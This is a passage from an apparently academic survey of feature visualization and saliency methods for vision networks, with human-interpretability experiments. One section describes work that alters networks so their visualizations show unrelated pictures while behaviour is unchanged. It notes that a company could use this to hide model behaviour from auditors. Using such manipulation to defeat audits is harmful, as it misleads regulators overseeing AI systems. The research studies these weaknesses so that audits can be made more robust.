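where p is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images, s is the activation of an SAE-style feature and β sets how strongly that activation counts. Each time the diffusion model removes some noise, the program also nudges the image in the direction that increases s. This avoids a real weakness of optimisation, since the single most probable image can be quite unlike typical ones. It does not remove the influence of the prior. With the two-number unit and β = 1, and with exp(−½(x₁² + k·x₂²)) as p, the samples scatter around (3, 4/k), the same point as before.

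Four human raters judged the clarity of these samples for 100 features from DINOv3, an image model trained without captions. The samples averaged 2.9 out of 4, compared with 1.9 for MACO pictures that activated the features about as strongly. The raters' descriptions of the samples were also more alike, but nobody knew the correct descriptions, so the raters could have agreed on a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues warn that a natural-image prior can favour plausible-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural.

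A prior can also enter through the starting image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises SAE features inside diffusion models, starting from an image the model generated with the feature amplified. The optimiser then takes only 100 steps, so the result may retain much of that first image. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) drops the separate optimisation for each image. Its system changes the codes of a trained generator to produce natural-looking preferred images for both network units and brain regions.

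### The price of a natural picture

In all these methods, a more natural picture is easier to read, but more of it comes from the prior. Fel and colleagues measured this tradeoff by removing parts of MACO one after another. The average class score was about 5 with both random transformations in place, 8 without the cropping, and nearly 12 without the cropping or the noise. Over the same steps, the pictures became less like real photographs, with a standard measure of the distance rising from 208 to 325.

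Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arrange the methods on a scale from no prior at all to dataset photographs, with learned generators next to the photographs. A weak prior produces pictures with little connection to how the network normally works, while a strong one brings back the misleading correlations in photographs. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both object to learned generators because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study. The objection seems right, and it also applies to hand-made priors, though to a lesser degree. A smoothness penalty has a simple, known effect, so it is easier to allow for than everything a generator has learned from a million photographs. A useful precaution would be to make the picture with several priors, report the activation each time, and trust mainly what stays the same.

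A strong image generator can produce realistic pictures that are wrong, as research on brain scans shows. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. They translate the brain activity into numbers that describe an image, and a text-to-image diffusion model turns these numbers into a picture. The methods did well on the dataset used to develop them, but its images fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes and giraffes, and the test images closely resembled the training images. On a dataset without this overlap, the pictures were realistic but often wrong, even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. The researchers then shuffled the values at each point in the brain across the test images, which destroys the information about what the person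 saw. They still got convincing results when they generated five pictures from the shuffled data and kept the one closest to the true image, as one of the original studies had done. They concluded that the methods mostly sorted brain activity into familiar categories and the generator supplied the rest. Researchers who visualise units can check the finished picture by putting it back through the network and measuring the activation, but this only confirms that the picture as a whole activates the unit, not which details matter.

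### What optimisation adds to photographs

Optimisation works when nobody has the training images, and it can produce combinations that no dataset contains. Researchers can also use it to ask how a picture would have to change to activate a second unit as well. The main argument for it, however, is that it can help identify causes. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, we cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the grass matters. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimisation can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause, since the program starts from noise and nothing leads it to add things that make no difference. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to the lawn mower, reasoning that if the image synthesised for that class contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass.

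The argument works best with a weak prior. Let x₁ now be the strength of the lawn mower and x₂ the strength of the grass, and let the activation be 3x₁, so that the grass has no effect at all. With the penalty ½(x₁² + x₂²), the optimum is (3, 0), a lawn mower without grass, as the argument predicts. But suppose the prior has learned from photographs that the two go together, with a correlation of 0.8. The corresponding penalty is

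(x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.72

and the optimum is (3, 2.4). The picture is now full of grass to which the unit does not respond. Since the lawn mower picture in Nguyen and colleagues' paper came from a learned generator, its grass is weaker evidence than they suggest. A more direct test would be to replace the grass with something else and measure the activation again.

Even with a weak prior, a single picture shows only one of the several peaks a unit may have. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise several pictures together and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, the ordinary picture showed eyes and downward curves and suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all shared a fur-like texture. Photographs broadly supported this reading, and one that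 activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. In a later layer, diverse pictures for one unit showed several kinds of ball. For unit 55 in mixed4e, the polysemantic unit from the first section, they showed cats, foxes and cars.

Diverse pictures can correct a description that is too narrow and reveal that a unit responds to unrelated things. They cannot show that the list of things it responds to is complete, because a stronger preference may keep a weaker one from ever appearing. The program may also divide the subject in ways that nobody would choose, for instance by blending footballs with tennis balls. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that requiring the pictures to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. When a new subject appears in a diverse set, researchers still have to find photographs of it and check that they activate the unit.

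## When the picture and the unit's behaviour come apart

Checking an optimised picture against photographs matters because the two can disagree completely. Researchers first found a similar problem with saliency maps, which people also judge by eye. A saliency map marks the pixels in a single photograph that supposedly mattered most to the network's prediction. If the network labels a photograph "junco" and the map traces the outline of a small bird, most viewers will conclude that the network based its answer on the bird.

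### Maps that outlast the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested their suspicion that some maps would trace the bird whatever the network had learned. They took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back until all the weights were random. After each step they remade the map for the same photograph. In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

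The simplest map shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. This map changed when the network's weights were randomised, and so did the one from GradCAM, which builds a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes almost the same gradient as the simplest map but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions and uses no trained network.

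The bird was still visible in the maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The maps also stayed similar to the originals by rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, as long as plus and minus signs were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So the maps had lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the label, even though a viewer would still have seen a bird.

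Both methods multiply a gradient by the photograph, which is why the bird is still visible. The product is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the gradient, and is usually large where a pixel is bright, so a photograph of a bird still looks like a bird after it is multiplied by random numbers.

The test can show that a map does not depend on what the network learned, but a map that does depend on it may still be wrong. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that pure noise passes easily because two maps of random speckle have nothing in common. They prove that, leaving negative correlations aside, uncorrelated maps get the best possible score on the test when similarity is measured with SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. This may partly explain why raw gradients, which are noisy, did so well.

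A failed test can mislead too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle, so a trained network and a random one might both reasonably yield a map of that object. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed on ordinary photographs, highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it can evidently reflect what a network has learned.

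Binder and colleagues add that randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above, and a faithful map should keep showing it as irrelevant. They also blurred the regions that a map ranked as important and measured how the class score changed. On this test, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

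Researchers still use the randomisation test, with some adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports how similar maps remain once all layers are random, but leaves out SSIM because of the objections from Binder and colleagues. It also assigns a similarity of zero to maps that become uniform, so a blank map counts as a perfect pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that some of its results depend on the method used to randomise the weights.

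The critics Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a map to explain a model if the map does not depend on that model. A viewer cannot tell whether it does by looking at the map.

This objection applies less to an optimised picture, because the program that makes it follows the unit's gradient at every step. It is still unclear whether the unit responds to photographs in the way the picture suggests.

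### Two meanings of "unreliable"

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They then give what they present as a more formal version. If m(u) is the picture that method m produces for unit u, the method is unreliable when there are two units u and v such that

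m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently.

The picture can change while the unit's behaviour stays the same, or stay the same while the behaviour differs.

When two units behave the same way but produce different pictures, the difference can be harmless. For example, both might respond to exactly the same photographs of cats, while one picture shows a cat's face from the left and the other from the right. It does more damage when units that behave differently produce the same picture, because viewers infer a unit's behaviour from its picture. If a cat detector and a feather detector can both produce the same picture of a cat, the picture alone can't establish even the weakest claim a viewer might make, that the unit responds to cats.

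### Feathers in photographs, doughnuts in pictures

Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered networks to show that both things can happen. Their method relies on optimised images differing from photographs at every stage, from the first noise to the finished picture. A small classifier they trained told the two apart 99.49 per cent of the time. It did equally well when they switched off the random shifts and rotations that visualization programs normally use, although this changed the pictures considerably.

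A unit has an activation for every possible image, and photographs are only a tiny fraction of those images. Its activations on photographs need not be related to its activations on the images an optimiser passes through. Someone could therefore build a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when visualised by optimisation.

This unit meets both versions of the definition. It behaves like the original feather unit on photographs but has a different picture, and it has the same picture as a doughnut unit but behaves differently.

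The researchers used this method on the whole last layer of InceptionV1, so that the visualization of each class unit showed a different class. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the network gives the correct class its highest score, fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. The researchers attribute this small loss to the classifier's occasional mistakes. On NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes, the altered network made the same prediction as the original 98.62 per cent of the time. The researchers could also make the visualizations show images unrelated to the network, including the Mona Lisa.

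A second demonstration altered the network ResNet-50 without using a classifier. Optimised images usually raise a unit's activation well above anything that photographs produce, so a modification that affects only those higher activations does not change the network's response to photographs. After such a modification, all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy stayed the same. Starting the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise gave the same result.

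They repeated this on a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. In this network, the activation ranges for photographs and optimised images were closer together, and for some units a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the optimised image. The manipulation still worked, but it now changed the network's response to some photographs, and accuracy fell from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent.

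Because these networks are not ordinary ones, the demonstrations cannot show how often training alone produces such a mismatch. They do show that inferring a unit's behaviour from its picture requires assuming that the unit processes optimised images and photographs in the same way. That assumption may be reasonable when researchers have trained the network themselves, but it is much less safe when the network comes from someone with a motive to hide something. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to conceal part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, and they cite earlier proposals to use feature visualization in audits.

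Even then, the company would need full access to the model, and the auditor would have to use a visualization method that the company anticipated. An auditor who knew of a particular trick could look for it. Geirhos and colleagues expect a long exchange of attacks and defences, as happened with adversarial examples. They also concede that the original feather and doughnut units are still in the network and keep their usual pictures, so not every picture is misleading. Later papers, including *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), extend the manipulation to top-activating photographs and whole circuits.

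### Following a picture through an unmodified network

To test whether the same mismatch occurs in unaltered networks, which matters more in practice, Geirhos and colleagues fed finished visualizations back into an ordinary InceptionV1 and recorded the activations in every layer. If a picture made for the "cat" unit shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do.

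They chose units in the last layer because each of these has a known job, which is to detect one class. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. It is 1 when both images put all the activations in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

- s, for two photographs of the same class
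- d, for two photographs of different classes
- v, for a visualization and a photograph of the same class

They then rescaled the result so that unrelated photographs score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

For example, with made-up values of 0.40 for s, 0.20 for d and 0.22 for v, the score is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. The visualization is only a tenth of the way from an unrelated photograph to one of the right class. The rescaling is necessary because even photographs of a cat and a pizza produce some of the same activations, so a raw correlation of 0.22 would be hard to interpret.

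InceptionV1 has 138 layers, counting sub-layers, and the researchers estimated that comparing all the validation photographs would take about 1,800 years. They therefore used ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualizations each, and sampled the pairs. They also left out photographs the network misclassified.

The similarity scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, meaning that photographs of cats resembled the cat visualizations about as little as they resembled photographs of flowers or pizza. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures led to the same conclusion.

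The rise near the end is not very reassuring. The program optimised the picture to activate a last-layer unit, so we would expect the activations just before that unit to look more like those from a photograph. In the early and middle layers, the activations that lead to the "cat" unit seem quite different from those a photograph produces. A viewer who sees whiskers in the picture therefore cannot conclude that whisker units in those layers also drive the score when the network receives a photograph.

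Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they tested only one visualization method, the one from *Feature Visualization* (2017), on only the last layer of one network. Units in the middle of a network are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which photographs should activate them. For the curve detectors, a well-studied case from an earlier layer, optimised pictures, photographs and drawn stimuli gave largely consistent results.

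The score also depends on every activation in a layer, including many that have little to do with the class. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which raises s. A visualization without the sky would score lower, even though leaving out incidental things is supposed to be an advantage of optimisation. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they object that the mismatch continues into layers thought to detect parts of objects, where it is harder to excuse.

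A reviewer suggested that the visualizations might fail simply because they are unusual images. The researchers recomputed the two reference values, s and d, with photographs from NINCO and from ImageNet-V2, a newer set with the same classes as ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, two same-class photographs from either set were much more alike than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph. This rules out a mild difference from ImageNet photographs as the explanation. However, both images in each pair were photographs, so they were unusual in the same way. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would have been a closer test, because a drawing, like a visualization, differs from a photograph in style, but it still shows the same thing.

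Passing the check would not prove much either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose all the cows in the training set stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the same units as the photographs, but a viewer would probably mistake the unit for a cow detector. Top-activating photographs pass automatically because they are photographs, even when what they share is incidental, like the clocks of unit 379.

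A method can also optimise something close to what the check measures, as VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, does. A good score for VITAL would partly result from how it makes the picture, so it would be weaker evidence than the same score for a method with a different objective. Images that excite a unit without resembling natural ones are still a difficulty for this family of methods, according to Zhou and colleagues.

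### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Better optimisation would not remove one further limitation. Suppose that x measures how clearly an image shows striped fur, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly, and that two units have the activations

f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect optimiser would produce the same picture of striped fur for both, with the same activation. But for a photograph with x = 0.9, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second only 0.12. The first responds to striped fur in proportion to how clear it is, while the second barely responds unless the example is almost perfect.

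Geirhos and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They treat a unit as a function f from images to numbers between 0 and 1, and they assume that visualization works perfectly. The viewer learns which images minimize and maximize f, and the values f_min and f_max. A decoder is any rule, whether a formula or a person's judgement, for predicting f(x) from this information for every image x.

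A decoder that ignores the pictures and predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. By the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For any decoder and any f, there is another function f′ of the same broad type, with the same minimum and maximum at the same locations, for which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range.

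The proof needs only two functions, both with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first, f₁, stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second, f₂, rises in a straight line from 0 to reach 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. The decoder has the same information about both functions, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 for each function, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. The decoder also cannot reliably predict whether f(0.5) is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

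The flat stretches simplify the argument, but they also mean that f₂ reaches its maximum at many points, so a real optimiser might stop at a different one. The functions x and x²⁰ avoid this problem. They differ most at about x = 0.85, where the gap is 0.81, so any single prediction there must be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues examined increasingly restrictive classes of function to see whether knowing more about the unit would help predict its behaviour from the visualization. In the table, "no" means that the visualization cannot guarantee a good prediction for every function in the class.

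| What the viewer knows about f | Can the viewer predict f(x), exactly or to a chosen accuracy? | Can the viewer tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises average error on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
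| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions f₁ and f₂ already cover several rows. Both are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a ReLU network can compute either one exactly. For convex functions, such as x and x²⁰, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half, but it does not disappear.

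The row for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, because these functions are so simple. Let x₁ be the amount of striped fur in an image and x₂ the amount of grass, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one unit computes x₁ and so ignores grass, while another computes 1 − x₂ and so responds to the absence of grass, ignoring fur. Both units reach their maximum of 1 on fur without grass and their minimum of 0 on grass without fur, but an image with both gives 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

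This case depends on the limits on the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image can make a weighted sum easier to recover. For the earlier two-number unit, 3x₁ + 4x₂, the optimum under an equal penalty was the pair of weights, (3, 4). Someone who knew the penalty and knew that the unit was linear could therefore have worked out its response to every image. Real units are not linear over the whole space of images, so this method does not carry over to them directly.

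Knowing a limit on the slope helps because the activation must then stay high near its maximum. If an activation that peaks at 1 when x = 1 can change by at most 1.5 per unit of x, it is at least 0.85 at x = 0.9. The viewer can then rule out x²⁰, which is about 0.12 there. This is little reassurance for real networks, since even the curve detectors reacted sharply to some tiny changes in a drawn curve.

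### How much weight the theorem can bear

The theorem is about guarantees, so it covers the worst case. For every unit that a viewer interprets correctly, there could be another with the same picture that the viewer gets wrong, but the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such misleading units. It is therefore consistent with experiments in which people do better than chance with these pictures. A viewer's habits of interpretation may happen to suit most of the units that training on photographs produces.

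The proof also measures a decoder by its largest error on any possible image, including images no camera would take. In the row for trained networks, the training data can be chosen to make the counterexample work. These conditions don't make the theorem wrong, but they limit what it implies about InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn, so the cases are not strange ones. They leave open how likely networks are to learn such functions, because answering that would require a much better understanding of what training produces.

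They tested one prediction of their own, that if simple functions are easier to interpret, people should do better with units that behave more linearly. They took 84 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could use the visualizations. Starting from photographs that activated each unit strongly, they ran the optimiser and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units with straighter paths at the start were somewhat easier for people (the rank correlation between the angle and the human score was −0.36). The relationship weakened over all 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness showed almost no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, since the result depends on the measure and the part of the path examined.

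The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most. Knowing a function's five highest points does little to restrict its values elsewhere, so replacing optimised pictures with top-activating photographs does not avoid the theorem. Measuring more of the function does avoid it, and a handful of photographs with x near 0.9 would be enough to tell the two striped-fur units apart. Sampling photographs from every level of activation, as researchers did for the curve detectors, therefore provides information that no improvement to the picture could.

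Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualization a useful tool. They advise researchers to use it to form ideas about what a unit might detect, and to confirm those ideas in some other way. They also recommend combining it with dataset images and running their similarity check on any new visualization method. In the longer run, they see more promise in networks whose structure makes units simpler or in methods that do not rely on maximising activation.

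## What people can predict from the pictures

The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues does not establish how well people can predict the behaviour of the units that training actually produces. Other researchers have measured this by showing someone pictures of what a unit responds to, then asking which of two new images will activate the unit more. If the pictures convey what the unit does, the person should usually be right.

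A high score is not enough, though, because people can guess some answers without the pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people are right 80 per cent of the time with the pictures and 75 per cent of the time without them, the pictures add only 5 percentage points. Much of the later disagreement about these experiments is about how to measure how often people are right without the pictures.

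### A choice between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind on units in the middle of a network, using InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly, and on the other side, nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time in this task, which psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice.

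Participants who saw feature visualizations, made with the 2017 procedure of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, chose correctly 82 per cent of the time. With top-activating photographs they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any example images they were close to chance. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result, 72 per cent with visualizations and 91 per cent with photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they scored about 65 per cent with a visualization and 73 per cent with a photograph.

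So the optimised pictures convey something, but less than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the two new images were also photographs. The researchers reply that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images, which is reasonable if the question is which pictures to use in practice. But the gap may partly reflect how easily people match one photograph to another, so it doesn't show that the optimised pictures contain less information.

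The experiments also addressed the common suspicion that published visualizations look clear because researchers choose the clearest ones. Participants did slightly better on units singled out as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed modest differences.

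Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the visualizations were. When Borowski and colleagues looked at individual trials, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image and could not explain how. So a participant may choose correctly without being able to say what the unit detects.

### Covering part of the image

If optimised pictures isolate the causes of a unit's activation, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue, they should help viewers predict what happens when part of an image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with photographs that strongly activate a unit. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed the square in one copy to make the unit's activation as low as possible, and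 in the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should change its response much more than covering the tail. Someone who thinks the unit responds to the whole dog would find it harder to predict which has the larger effect.

The experiment had 323 participants, recruited online and divided into groups that saw different example images or none. Those who saw feature visualizations were right 67 per cent of the time, and those who saw no examples 60 per cent. The other groups saw top-activating photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They scored between 66 and 67 per cent, so the visualizations had no measurable advantage over the other kinds of example.

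Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right about 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied part of the image. This explains why people without examples scored well above 50 per cent. They could assume that a unit responds to something prominent, which was often true.

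Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. But the task has limits. A square of fixed size may hide only part of what matters, and in some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. The result counts against the claim that people learn more about causes from these pictures than from photographs, though it does not refute the claim that optimisation isolates causes.

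### Larger networks and an automatic score

Both experiments used InceptionV1, already an old network. There were reasons to expect newer networks to be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to store several features in the same unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled images, others on 400 million images with captions. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

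Participants who saw photographs as examples scored about 80 per cent for every network, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than feature visualizations for every network. One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, which should leave fewer noise patterns for an optimiser to exploit. Its visualizations helped participants more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but less than photographs.

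Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that computes what they call the Machine Interpretability Score.

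The program has the same images as a participant: a set E⁺ of strongly activating examples, a set E⁻ of weakly activating ones, and two new images, q⁺ and q⁻. It measures how alike two images look with DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to human judgements. For each new image q, it averages the similarity to each set, written s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻), and takes the difference:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

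It then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply the probability responds to the difference. The researchers fitted α to a small part of the human data. The unit's final score is the average of p over 20 choices.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating examples and 0.4 to the others, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.2 and −0.1, which are 0.3 apart. With α = 10, p is σ(10 × 0.3) = σ(3), or about 0.95.

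The program's scores for individual units correlated with people's at 0.80. Because each human score came from only about 30 answers, even a perfect program could have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then picked the untested units that the program rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the units rated easiest, worst on those rated hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the program made its predictions before the data were collected.

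The program forms no description of the unit, and its only information about the unit is which images belong to which set. It still predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise in those scores allows, so participants could also be matching images by overall appearance. A high score shows that a unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest ones, but not that anyone has worked out what the unit detects.

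Because scoring took few resources, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly uses automatic measures of how clear a set of example images is and whether it contains several distinct meanings. Its user studies compare these measures with human judgements.

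### What a grid of nine leaves out

In the standard version of the task, the examples and the correct answer both come from the images that activate the unit most strongly. Suppose a unit fires on 5,000 images in a dataset. The top 50 all show dogs, as do 990 (a fifth) of the other 4,950. A grid of nine images from the top 50 shows only dogs, and nearly anyone would call this a dog unit. But only 1,040 of the 5,000 images show dogs, so 79 per cent of the images the unit fires on show something else.

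The nine images are a poor sample of what the unit responds to, because researchers selected them by activation, and the images that activate this unit strongly tend to show dogs. Nine images drawn at random from the 5,000 would have included about two dogs on average, and the chance of drawing nine dogs would have been less than one in a million.

Weighting each firing by its strength, as Cammarata and colleagues did for unit 379, changes the result only a little. Suppose the top 50 images each have an activation of 10 and the other 4,950 average 1, whether or not they show dogs. The unit's total output is then 500 + 4,950 = 5,450. Dogs account for 500 + 990 = 1,490 of it, or 27 per cent, so most of the output still comes from other subjects.

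A participant who decides that this is a dog unit will still get every answer right in the standard task, as long as the weakly activating photographs contain no dogs. If the correct image instead comes from the other 4,950, it shows a dog only a fifth of the time. The participant has to guess in the remaining cases, so the same description gives an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60 per cent.

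In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two networks. They kept the same examples but chose the new photographs from less extreme activations, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and for feature visualizations it fell close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task did not necessarily stay easy.

This could have happened because different subjects appear lower in the range, as in the dog example, or because the same subject appears there less clearly. The researchers found that the units' activations formed one smooth distribution that tapered off, rather than separate groups, and concluded that the harder photographs should reflect the same behaviour as the easier ones. But activations for dogs and other subjects could overlap enough to produce a smooth distribution too. To find out which explanation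 is right, someone would have to look at photographs from the middle of the range, as Cammarata did for the curve detectors.

### Ruling out the wrong answer

The choice of contrast images can also make the task too easy. If all the strongly activating examples show fish and all the weakly activating ones show monkeys, a participant can reject a new photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit detects in fish. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) noticed this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which compares single units with directions spread over many units.

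The researchers found these directions by non-negative matrix factorisation. Like an SAE, this method rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions, but neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative. For each of 80 units in ResNet50, they took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. One group of participants then saw images for the single units, and another saw images for the directions.

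In the second experiment, the researchers made elimination harder by choosing contrast images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. They repeated this version with VGG16, an older network. Altogether, the three experiments had 481 participants and 16,835 responses.

| Network and contrast images | Correct with single units | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
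| ResNet50, any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the learned directions every time, and the advantage in ResNet50 grew from about 5 to 9 percentage points when it was harder to answer by elimination. This fits the idea that single units mix several features and that a good dictionary separates them. The learned directions also became easier to interpret in deeper layers, whereas the single units showed no clear trend.

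Each small dictionary came from photographs already selected for one unit, so the experiments did not test a dictionary for a whole layer. The method also finds patterns that recur across images, so we would expect its top images to look alike. Since even an arbitrary direction often has coherent top images, a third group who saw images for arbitrary directions would have helped to show how much of the advantage came from the dictionary. Colin and colleagues also concede that matching the categories removed only part of the shortcut.

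A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much elimination helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images should give almost no information about what the unit prefers, so participants should have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

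The difference between these two baselines can reverse a comparison. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. But the ResNet-50's score is 23 percentage points above its new baseline, which is what people achieve without useful examples, while the transformer's is about 26 points above its own.

### Pointing and naming

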